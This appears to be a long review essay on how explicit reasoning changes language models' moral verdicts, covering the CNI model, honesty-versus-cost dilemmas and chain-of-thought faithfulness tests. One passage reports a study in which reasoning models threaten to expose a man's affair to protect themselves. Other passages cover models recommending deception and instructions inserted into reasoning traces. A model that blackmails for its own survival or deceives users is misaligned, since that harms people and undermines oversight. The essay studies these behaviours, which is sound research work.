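Emotion is easier to classify as irrelevant when a decision has fixed rules. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on nine decisions about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one loan decision, the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the model should refuse. One version adds a vivid story of hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of about the same length. A third raises the score to 700, so the model should approve.

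The hardship stories had almost no effect, changing the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Decisions differed in only 2.9% of matched pairs, in both directions. When the evidence changed, the models gave the right new answer 82.2% of the time. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals where the quality of the documents was debatable. These models therefore responded to changes in evidence far more than to hardship stories, without any separate reasoning before the verdict.

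The shift was still only +1.0 points when Chun and Elkins removed the original prompts' instruction to ignore the stories, so obedience to that instruction probably doesn't explain the small effect. In a separate test, they removed the rules against considering hardship and placed the story among the facts of the case. The shift was +2.4 points, with an interval of −1.1 to +5.8. Directly ordering the models to approve regardless of the rules had a much larger effect, raising the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%.

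Chun and Elkins then tested two reasoning models on the nine decisions. The emotional story shifted o3-mini's decisions by +0.7 points (interval −9.7 to +11.6) and R1's by −3.3 points (interval −13.7 to +7.2). Both intervals include zero.

This can't show that reasoning protects a model from emotional appeals, because the shift in the ordinary models was already close to zero. That left room for reasoning to increase the shift but almost none to reduce it (a floor effect).

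The intervals are wide partly because only 581 of the 720 answers were usable. About a quarter of o3-mini's answers were unusable, mostly because they didn't follow the required format. Missing answers can also shift a model's approval rate when none of its decisions changed. Suppose R1 always approves one loan and always refuses another. If more of its answers about the first loan are missing from the emotional version, its overall approval rate will be lower in that version.

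That seems to be what happened. The shift was exactly zero for both models within each of the nine decisions. The evidence that emotional stories didn't affect these particular decisions is therefore stronger than the wide intervals suggest.

In every trace for the emotional version, R1 mentioned the story and explicitly rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. R1 may have been identifying an irrelevant detail and setting it aside, as the correction hypothesis predicts, or it may have written the rejection because the prompt labelled the story inadmissible and required the model to list the inadmissible facts it had ignored. The ordinary models' decisions were equally stable without a trace.

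Reasoning would probably help more when the rules require judgment. Chun and Elkins gave the eight original models three such cases. In one, a student has finished 40% of an assignment, and the model must decide whether that counts as "substantial progress". Adding an emotional story raised approvals in this case by 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9). The approval rate shifted by 50 points for Llama-3-8B and by 36.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The overall result could be chance, since it was the largest shift among many comparisons and the other two cases showed almost no shift. But a case like this is a much better test of whether reasoning has an effect than a loan with a fixed credit threshold, and the test of o3-mini and R1 included only the nine clear-cut decisions.

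## Testing responses to consequences, norms and costs

Suppose Carla can open a gate that will save a campsite but drown a fisherman. If five people are asleep at the campsite and a model tells her to open the gate, its verdict looks utilitarian. But if the model gives the same verdict when the campsite is empty and only a few tents would be saved, the number of lives at stake has no influence on its verdict. A study that uses only the five-sleeper version can show that reasoning makes a model choose the better outcome more often. To find out whether reasoning makes the model respond more to outcomes, researchers have to vary them, for example by changing the number of people at the campsite.

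### The CNI model

This problem first arose in moral psychologists' studies of people. In 2017, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues proposed a solution in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*. Their CNI model estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

Each dilemma comes in four versions. In two, acting causes harm that a norm forbids, and in the other two it prevents harm that a norm tells people to prevent. In each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the costs in one version and smaller in the other. Carla's dilemma could be adapted as follows, with invented figures for how often a model says she should act.

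| At the campsite | The act in question | Better consequences | Norm | Says act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sleepers | Open the gate, drowning the fisherman | Act | Don't act | 50% |
| Only tents | Open the gate, drowning the fisherman | Don't act | Don't act | 30% |
| Only tents | Stop a colleague from opening the gate | Act | Act | 70% |
| Five sleepers | Stop a colleague from opening the gate | Don't act | Act | 50% |

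The model treats each answer as the end of a branching path, or processing tree. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If neither decides the matter, the answer is inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. Adding up the paths that end in action gives four equations:

P(act | norm forbids, benefits greater) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

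P(act | norm forbids, benefits smaller) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm requires, benefits greater) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm requires, benefits smaller) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

C is therefore the amount by which the rate of acting rises when acting becomes the better option. In the table, the rate rises by 20 points under either norm, so C is 0.20. Changing the norm while holding the consequences fixed also raises the rate by 20 points. In the equations, that gap equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The remaining 60% of answers depend on neither factor, and half of them are to act, so I is 0.50.

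With real data, researchers fit all four rates at once by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. Because there are four rates and only three parameters, they can also check whether the model fits. In the model, consequences have the same effect under both norms, so a clear difference in the data means the model is wrong.

The equation for the standard dilemma, with five sleepers and the gate shut, shows why that dilemma is ambiguous on its own. Suppose reasoning raises the rate of acting from 50% to 60%. C may have risen to 0.36, N may have fallen to zero, or I may have fallen to about 0.33. Only the first would mean the model had become more responsive to consequences.

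This ambiguity has misled researchers before. People high in psychopathy make more utilitarian choices in standard dilemmas, although this probably doesn't mean they care more about the greater good. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison in which people high in psychopathy had C = 0.13, N = 0 and I = 0.53, while people low in it had C = 0.27, N = 0.36 and I = 0.59. With these values, the equations predict that the high group will sacrifice one person to save several 54% of the time and the low group 46%, even though the high group responds less to consequences.

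### Baron and Goodwin's objections

The versions in which Carla stops a colleague are the weak point of the design, because changing the act also changes the strength of the norm and some of the consequences. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that the norm against killing someone is much stronger than any norm requiring people to stop somebody else from killing. Overruling a colleague may also cause resentment or weaken the chain of command, and the colleague may know something Carla doesn't.

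Baron and Goodwin also object to treating a preference for inaction as separate from moral rules. "First, do no harm" is a moral rule, and someone who follows it will often decline to act.

Gawronski and colleagues accept that a preference for inaction can reflect a moral rule, but reply that their parameters describe patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. Someone who refuses to kill but feels no duty to prevent killing will show a higher I (inaction) parameter. Someone who also feels that duty will show a higher N (norms) parameter.

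They also rechecked their six basic dilemmas. Five generally worked as intended. The sixth concerned a ransom that would save a journalist but pay for the kidnappers' weapons. Changing the norm in this dilemma had no clear effect on answers in six of eight studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Dropping the dilemma changed whether a result was statistically significant in only one of 24 comparisons. The model's predictions fitted the answers acceptably in 21 of 23 published studies.

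Baron and Goodwin (2021) responded in a second article, also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. They concede that the model fits well, but it could still give wrong estimates. They are mainly concerned that the model depends on what they call perverse answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences, such as drowning the fisherman to save the tents. People probably give most of these answers because they read the story differently from the experimenters. A group with a lower N may simply have read more of the stories differently.

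Their example is a choice between a cancer-screening test that is available to everyone and saves 1,000 lives and one that is available to only half the population and saves 1,100. Suppose half of the participants always follow the norm of equal treatment, the other half always save more lives, and nobody gives a perverse answer. C is then 0.5 and N is 1, so (1 − C)(1 − N) is zero and the answers contain no information about I.

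This is a serious problem for applying the CNI model to language models. A capable language model will rarely recommend drowning a man to save tents, so its preference for inaction may be impossible to estimate. Reasoning could also change how a language model reads an ambiguous story, which would alter its measured sensitivity to consequences (C) or norms (N) without changing the weight it gives to either. Testers can check for this by asking the language model, in separate conversations, which outcome is worse and which norm applies.

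The estimates also depend on the order of the branches. If the tree considers the norm before the consequences, the invented rates above give a C of 0.25 and an N of 0.20, the reverse of the original estimates. Gawronski and colleagues found that switching the order changed the statistical significance of only 3 of their 24 comparisons and reversed none of the effects. Even so, nobody should put much weight on whether C is larger than N. The percentage-point gaps between the four versions don't depend on the order, so testers should report those as well. The change in a gap when reasoning is turned on is the interaction between feature and mode described earlier.

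### What reflection does in people

According to psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, utilitarian judgments come from reflection and rule-following judgments come from automatic emotion. Part of the evidence for this theory was that people make fewer utilitarian choices when a second task occupies their attention. But in two experiments that Gawronski and colleagues analysed with the CNI model, the second task increased people's general preference for inaction and had no clear effect on their sensitivity to consequences.

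Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) tested the effect of reflection in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Participants judged whether the acts in 48 dilemmas were acceptable. Some had to think about reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on their intuitions. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes the three experiments in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

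| Experiment | Participants | Sensitivity to norms | Sensitivity to consequences | Action or inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, online | 165 | Higher with reasons | No clear difference | More action with reasons |
| 2, students in a laboratory | 249 | Higher with reasons | Higher with reasons | More inaction with reasons |
| 3, online | 503 | Higher with reasons | No clear difference | No clear difference |

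Only the effect on sensitivity to norms appeared every time, and it is the opposite of what we would expect from dual-process theory. The effect on sensitivity to consequences appeared in one of three attempts, so it may be real but small, or it may be due to chance.

In the third experiment, another group thought about their intuitions before answering. Their sensitivity to norms didn't rise in the same way, and the time people spent deliberating didn't consistently explain the results. Thinking about reasons therefore seems to matter more than thinking in general. But participants could think of any reasons they liked, so the experiments can't show which kinds of reasons had an effect.

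The same design would work well for a language model. A tester could ask it to write out reasons in one condition and to describe its first reaction at similar length in another, then compare how much its answers differ between the four versions in each condition. Most research on models has instead measured how often they choose a particular kind of answer.

### Do reasoning models favour outcomes?

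*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, from a workshop at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, compares fast, intuitive answers with explicit reasoning in taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and cases where principles for AI conflict. Models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions, while those with reasoning tended to favour "consequentialist or rule-based choices", which sometimes sacrificed autonomy or privacy.

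Consequentialist and rule-based choices are often opposites, so this finding doesn't support a general shift towards outcomes. Reasoning may push models towards whichever explicit principle suits the case. That would fit the guidance hypothesis, but testing it would require changing the feature that the principle depends on.

The claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian rests largely on the study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. Himmelreich traced much of their trolley result to refusals by GPT-4o. Himmelreich's full re-test used two models without reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. Each model received four wordings of each dilemma, 100 times per wording. The original wording named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I…?" The other three each changed one thing. The table gives the share of answers in favour of sacrificing one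 person for five.

| Dilemma | Model | Original | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Story described in full | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
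| Footbridge | GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge | o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge | o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley problem, the reasoning effect disappeared when the prompt described the story or asked about permissibility. On the footbridge problem, both reasoning models favoured the sacrifice more often than GPT-4o under every wording, by 2 to 71 points. The smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

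Refusals still complicate the footbridge results. With the original wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and o3 55%. When they answered, both mostly rejected the sacrifice, o3-mini by 12 answers to 2 and o3 by 40 to 5. A reasoning model can therefore favour the sacrifice more often than GPT-4o and still usually reject it.

Himmelreich treats GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample because it has no reasoning mode and still gives utilitarian answers to the trolley problem. But it also answered "yes" when the prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its 100% score is better evidence of a bias toward the word "yes" than of a moral view.

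The date of the test also mattered. GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. If a tester had run one model in the first week and another in the second, this drift could have looked like an effect of reasoning.

The results also allow a rough test of how models respond to a moral feature, though Himmelreich doesn't use them this way. In both dilemmas one person dies and five live, but in the footbridge problem the person has to be pushed. With the story described in full, the rate of choosing to sacrifice the one person fell from 100% to 0% in both models without reasoning. It fell from 100% to 71% in o3-mini and from 94% to 43% in o3, which refused to answer 30% of the footbridge prompts. The reasoning models therefore responded less to the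 push. This is an improvement if only the number of deaths matters, but a loss if it is worse to use a person's body to stop the trolley. Since these are different models, reasoning may not be the cause.

Neither dilemma varied the number of people saved, and models may find it hard to respond correctly to that number. *CORDA* (2026) gave models a ranked set of moral principles to apply. When the set included a rule against directly harming someone, most scored between 0.87 and 0.99. When it required them to minimise the proportion of people harmed, they scored between 0.72 and 0.93. A model can check a prohibition by looking at one option, but it has to compare options to find the smallest proportion, and models made these comparisons inconsistently. Written reasoning might help, because the model can write down the proportions before comparing them. Samway and colleagues found that the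 reasoning of more capable models became more consequentialist when the groups were of unequal size.

Without explicit instructions, nearly every model in *CORDA* put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm, but nearly all the models Himmelreich tested favoured pulling the lever. Whether models are utilitarian by default seems to depend on the dilemma, which is another reason to study how their answers change.

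### The cost of honesty

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a same-model comparison, varied a consequence in small steps. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. The user can correct the manager or silently accept the praise. Telling the truth means losing a raise, which ranges from $1,000 to $100,000 in different versions. In another dilemma, a player finds a bug that guarantees victory in an online match, and the prize money varies over the same range.

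The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. For direct answers, they measured the probability the model gave to each option immediately after the story. For answers with reasoning, they first told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no stated length, and then measured the same probabilities. They counted a recommendation as deceptive if it favoured the option that people had labelled deceptive. The results therefore concern the advice a model gives, which may differ from what it would do itself.

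When answering directly, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised the probability of honesty in every model family, and longer reasoning generally raised it further. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, though the amount of reasoning made little difference.

Yuan and colleagues also show that when models answered directly, they were less likely to recommend honesty the more money it would cost. The researchers don't report whether reasoning changes this response to cost or only makes models recommend honesty more often at every cost level. The invented figures below show why this distinction matters.

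| | Honest at $1,000 | Honest at $100,000 | Average | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 90% | 70% | 80% | −20 points |
| Reasoning raises honesty equally | 95% | 75% | 85% | −20 points |
| Reasoning weakens the response to cost | 88% | 82% | 85% | −6 points |
| Reasoning strengthens the response to cost | 99% | 71% | 85% | −28 points |

All three outcomes with reasoning would give the same overall result, a five-point gain in honesty. Which outcome would be best depends on the moral principle. If people should never take credit for a colleague's work, the size of the raise is irrelevant and a weaker response to it is an improvement. If a large enough loss can excuse staying silent, a model that ignored the loss would miss a relevant consideration. Yuan and colleagues could determine which outcome occurs by fitting one more interaction to their existing data.

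People seem to show the opposite effect. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which time pressure made people more honest. Ng and colleagues found that reflection made people more responsive to norms, but this doesn't contradict the honesty result, because judging an act in a story is different from deciding whether to lie in a game.

### Are honest answers just more stable?

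Yuan and colleagues doubt that the arguments in the reasoning fully explain the gain in honesty. They gave Gemini 3 Flash reasoning traces from Gemma 27B, cut off before the decision, and asked it to predict what Gemma had recommended. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma had recommended honesty, but only 53% of the time when Gemma had recommended deception, which they describe as no better than chance.

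Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive traces and only about 3% of the honest ones. Half of the sample was deceptive, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. Gemini leaned heavily towards predicting honesty, but the traces still gave it a good deal of information about the decision.

In their geometric explanation, a model's internal states form a space where honest answers occupy a large region and deceptive ones occupy small, scattered regions. Each word of reasoning moves the model through this space. The longer it reasons, the more likely it is to move from a small region to the large one, whatever the words are.

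In support, they show that deceptive answers are easier to overturn than honest ones. They tried paraphrasing the dilemma, generating a new trace, and adding random noise to the model's internal activations while it reasoned. These changes turned many deceptive answers honest but few honest answers deceptive.

A model's overall preference for honesty would produce much of that asymmetry without any special geometry. Suppose a model recommends honesty 80% of the time on every dilemma, with each run independent of the last. A new run will then differ from an honest first answer 20% of the time and from a deceptive one 80% of the time, which makes deception look fragile.

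A more direct test compared pairs of traces that ended in the same answer. The researchers moved in small steps from the internal state at the end of one trace to the state at the end of the other, and checked whether the answer's probability stayed above 50% throughout. It did on every path between honest answers. Between deceptive answers, it stayed above 50% on 161 of 192 paths in Gemma 12B and 146 of 294 in Olmo 7B, but on every path in Gemma 4B and Qwen 4B. Adding noise produced only modest differences in those last two models. The geometric account therefore has good support in some models but little in others.

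Reasoning also made different models honest on different dilemmas. Of the dilemmas where reasoning turned a deceptive answer honest in at least one of two models, on average only 17% changed this way in both. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect depends on each model's quirks and not on features of the dilemmas. But a dilemma can count for a model only if the model's direct answer was deceptive, so some of the mismatch must come from differences in which dilemmas the models answered deceptively without reasoning.

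In an appendix analysis, the researchers took dilemmas where reasoning had changed the answer and asked the model for a verdict after each sentence of its trace. Often the instruction to deliberate had already made the answer honest before the model wrote anything. Comparisons of answers with and without reasoning therefore partly measure the effect of the prompt.

Models also tended to favour whichever option came last, and more reasoning generally weakened this bias. Reasoning increased honesty more when the deceptive option came last, as we would expect if it was partly correcting the bias. But reasoning also increased honesty in nearly all the other cases, so the order of the options can't explain the whole effect.

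### Reacting too much to added context

Sauter and Schirmer measured how edits to a dilemma change the probability that a model breaks a rule. The models that broke rules least in the original stories shifted about as much as the others when the context changed. This is the best evidence that how often a model follows a rule barely predicts how much the context will affect its choices.

In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, changing a stranger into someone close had the largest effect, at 12.2 points. Describing suffering vividly shifted responses by 10.5 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule shifted them by 8.3. For most models, by contrast, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

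Some models overreacted to added context. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's responses moderately but completely reversed some models' preferences. Adding that someone had suffered "sleepless nights and anxiety" also reversed the preferences of some Claude and GPT-4-series models. Models underreacted in another dilemma, in which someone was under a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. Extra context shifted people's responses a lot but the models' responses very little.

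To spell out benefits, Sauter and Schirmer added phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life", which made the outcomes explicit without changing them. A reader who had already worked out the outcome would learn nothing new. On a strictly utilitarian view, the edit only changes the framing, and a large response to it is a fault. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) similarly presented dilemmas with and without a statement of the consequences. Each model made the same decision both times in 73% to 97% of cases, so most of the influence came from the dilemma itself.

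Sauter and Schirmer's check with reasoning turned on covered two models. The table gives the average rise in the probability of breaking the rule.

| Model | Edit | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Benefits spelled out | 5.3 points | 6.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | Suffering described vividly | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | Stranger becomes someone close | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
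| Qwen3-8B | Benefits spelled out | 17.5 points | 11.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Suffering described vividly | 6.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Stranger becomes someone close | 6.1 points | 5.1 points |

Reasoning reduced the response in five of the six comparisons, but only the 5.9-point drop in Qwen3-8B is large enough to be interesting. Reasoning changed Qwen's answers to the original stories by only 0.3 points, but it made the model 5.4 points less likely to break the rule in the edited stories, so a study that tested only the originals would have missed this effect.

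If the edit changes only the framing, the correction hypothesis predicts Qwen's smaller response. But this is one result from one small model, and Sauter and Schirmer don't give a margin of error for it. They also don't say whether reasoning prevented the complete reversals, such as those in the case about banning a user. That would be more useful to know than the average.

### Agreement with human labels

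Some studies have tested whether reasoning makes a model's verdicts agree more often with people's. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin, Levine and colleagues introduced MoralCoT, a series of prompts for judging whether someone may break a rule. The prompts ask about the rule's purpose and who would be better or worse off before asking for a verdict. MoralCoT predicted people's judgments better than existing models did. Other tests compare a label given on its own with a label given after a reason.

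A model can often agree with people and still respond to the wrong things. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 45% of the original scenarios and an older model, OpenHermes, on 35%. But when the scenarios were changed to spell out benefits, the shifts in OpenHermes's answers had a correlation of 0.52 with the shifts in people's answers, compared with 0.06 for GPT-5.1. When the scenarios were changed to make suffering vivid, the correlations were 0.61 for OpenHermes and 0.11 for GPT-5.1. These gaps are wide, though the figures are imprecise because there were only 20 scenarios.

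Reasoning could also make a model more sensitive to a moral feature without improving its agreement with people. Suppose 30 of 100 stories about queue-jumping involve an emergency, and people excuse the queue-jumping only in those 30. A model that never excuses it agrees with people 70% of the time. After reasoning, the model excuses it in 20 of the 30 emergencies and in 20 of the other 70 stories. It still agrees with people 70% of the time, but it now excuses queue-jumping more often in emergencies (67%) than in other stories (29%).

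## Testing whether the reasoning text drives the verdict

When a model reasons before judging and then excuses queue-jumping mostly in emergencies, its written reasoning may have led to those verdicts. The model may instead have been inclined toward each verdict as soon as it read the story, and then written reasons to match. Either process would produce the same verdicts and might produce the same reasoning text.

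Telling these apart means asking whether different written reasoning would have caused a different verdict on the same dilemma. In the earlier notation, a tester keeps *d* fixed, replaces the reasoning *r* with another text *r*′, and compares P(*v* | *d*, *r*) with P(*v* | *d*, *r*′).

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the verdict, so it depends on the verdict as well as the reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether changing a step that should affect the answer changes the answer predictably. If a model writes that five people will drown and concludes that Carla should open the gate, changing "five" to "zero" in its reasoning should reverse the verdict. Reasoning that passes this check can still mislead, because it may omit something else that influenced the verdict.

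### Replacing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. Models relied heavily on their reasoning on some tasks and didn't use it at all on others, so we can't infer from results on maths or general knowledge how much they rely on it for moral dilemmas.

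An appendix to *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, reports a test on 30 scenarios that each pose a choice between two actions. Experts in moral philosophy had written about 500 words of reasoning for each side. The researchers first recorded which action each model chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced the model's reasoning with an expert's text and recorded the choice again, averaging over five trials. The table shows how often the choice changed.

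| Model | Expert argues for the model's own choice | Expert argues for the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-30B (labelled GPT-5-mini in the results) | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

The label in the second row is probably a mistake, because the text describes three open-weight models and names Qwen-30B, and outsiders can't replace GPT-5-mini's hidden reasoning.

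The opposite-choice results would be hard to interpret without the same-choice condition. An expert's essay differs from a model's trace in style and length as well as in what it argues for, and any of these differences might change the model's choice. In the same-choice condition, the essay's style is still unfamiliar, but it supports the choice the model already made. These essays changed at most about one choice in ten, so the side the expert took must account for most of the effect, roughly 79 to 83 percentage points.

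This control is imperfect because an essay that agrees with the model also encourages it to keep its choice, which hides some random variation. Measuring that variation would require a second trace from the model itself. But rerunning a choice between two actions should change it no more than half the time, so noise can't explain rates above 80%. The small sample of 30 scenarios is a bigger limitation, since the 95% interval around GPT-oss's 80.7% runs from about 63% to 91%.

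The experiment in *MoReBench* shows that text can change a model's verdict, but not that the model's own reasoning does. For example, a model might tell Carla to open the gate whether or not it reasons first, but answer no after reading 500 expert-written words against opening it. The paper's conclusion that reasoning is probably faithful in its moral scenarios is therefore stronger than the experiment supports.

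The models may also have copied the expert's decision without weighing the reasons, since an essay that argues for an action will usually name it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give grounds for this worry in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three reasoning models 50 questions, such as who the five greatest scientists of the 20th century were. The models almost always included Einstein in that list. The researchers then inserted a passage into the reasoning trace telling the model to leave him out, either because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name or because the model hated humans.

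Across the 50 questions, the expected item still appeared in only 7% to 14% of the two Qwen models' answers, whichever reason the passage gave. It appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's answers with the plausible reason and 26% with the absurd one. The models seem mostly to have followed the instruction, because the absurd reason should have worked much less well if they had been weighing the reasons.

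A better moral test would change the reasons and leave the conclusion unstated. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models that had no special training in reasoning. They used GPT-5 to make minimal edits to each model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. One of their four tasks was moral and asked whether everyday actions such as "telling on people" are appropriate. On that task, the edited reasoning changed 10% to 38% of answers, depending on the model, while replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 2%.

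These rates are far lower than those in *MoReBench*. Withholding the conclusion is one possible explanation, but the questions were also much easier, and Cox and colleagues edited only reasoning that had led to a correct answer. A model probably relies little on its reasoning when the answer is obvious.

### Text the model might have written itself

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues come closer to testing a model's own reasoning in *Thought Branches* (2025). They cut a reasoning trace at a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there many times. The model's internal state at the cut depends only on the text so far, so chance determines which sentence it writes next. They can then attribute differences in the model's final action to the sentences it wrote after the cut.

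They applied this to a scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on how often four reasoning models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences fitted poorly with the surrounding text, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. A model has less opportunity to ignore or override inserted reasoning when the whole trace is replaced, as in *MoReBench*.

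Removing sentences that read like the model's motive, such as a declaration that its survival came before other ethical considerations, had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. By analogy, when a model reasons about a moral question, a sentence that names a principle could affect the verdict less than a plainer one that compares the options.

### Changing the language of the reasoning

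Testers can also change the reasoning by asking the model to reason in another language. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models 847 conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 scenarios adapted from a Chinese benchmark. The story and the reasoning could each be in English or Chinese. The researchers tested 13 models, nine of them in all four combinations.

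Li and colleagues report that the language of the reasoning contributed about twice as much variance as the language of the story. Their figures are average changes in how often a model blamed the narrator. The table also includes flip rates, averaged from their results for each model.

| What changed between English and Chinese | Change in blame rate, Reddit | Change in blame rate, Chinese scenarios | Flip rate, Reddit | Flip rate, Chinese scenarios |
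|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points | 17.8% | 13.1% |

Changing the language of the reasoning did not flip more verdicts than translating the story did. The flips it caused were more one-sided, usually towards leniency when the reasoning was in Chinese, while those caused by translating the story largely cancelled out. Li and colleagues ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero, so neither flip rate can be compared with how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun.

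The instruction to reason in Chinese changed several other things. It told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to adopt a persona. In one Reddit story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. A model blamed her when everything was in English but not when everything was in Chinese. In the Chinese version, it mentioned the awkwardness of shared bathing in Chinese family culture, although China doesn't come up in the original story.

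To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. This removed between 12% and 33% of the flips. The test used only 30 stories, and the drop in one model's flip rate (Ernie's, from 50.0% to 36.7%) is a difference of four stories.

The Chinese traces also had only about a quarter as many characters. Each Chinese character carries more meaning, so the count exaggerates the difference in length, but shorter explanations did tend to accompany lenient verdicts. The models may have been lenient partly because they deliberated less.

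Some models also didn't always follow the instruction about which language to reason in. When told to reason in English about a Chinese story, Ernie did so 37% of the time on the Reddit set and never on the other set. In the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, changing the reasoning language shifted the blame rate by 5.2 points and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. That is a ratio of about 1.5, so the twofold figure depends heavily on models that often didn't follow the instruction.

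Having a model with the same persona answer directly, without written reasoning, would help isolate the effect of the reasoning text. If telling the model that it is a native Chinese speaker made its direct verdicts equally lenient, the written reasoning would not be the cause of the leniency.

Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model's verdicts depended on considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority. The ranking stayed much the same across all four combinations (average rank correlation 0.88), but the models' overall tendency to assign blame changed. In the earlier regression, this resembles a change in β₂, the effect of the mode, more than a change in β₃, the interaction between feature and mode. Reasoning in another language can therefore change many verdicts without much changing which moral features most influence them.

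The structure of the reasoning can also matter. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, compared six OpenAI models' answers on 100 scenarios with the benchmarks' labels. The answers matched 60.8% of the time when the models followed four set steps and could draw on any ethical theory. They matched 53% to 54% of the time without the steps or when the prompt imposed a single theory. The single-theory figures average over five theories, some of which may disagree with the labels. Here too, the instructions changed along with the reasoning, so the experiment can't show that the text alone made the difference.

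### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Prompts that ask for a tentative answer get the model to write an early verdict. If the elaboration hypothesis is right, a model should have an early verdict even when it hasn't written it down. Cox and colleagues looked for this unwritten verdict in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. From 500 training examples per task, they calculated the direction that separates future yes answers from future no answers:

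*w* = (average activations before a yes) − (average activations before a no)

A linear probe measured how closely the activations for each new question pointed in this direction. The probe's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen yes case points further in the yes direction than a randomly chosen no case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUC range across the five models and the results of the replacement tests.

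| Task | Probe's AUC | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when edited reasoning implied the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this everyday action appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

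The probe predicted the answers to the moral questions almost perfectly. It did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote the reasoning.

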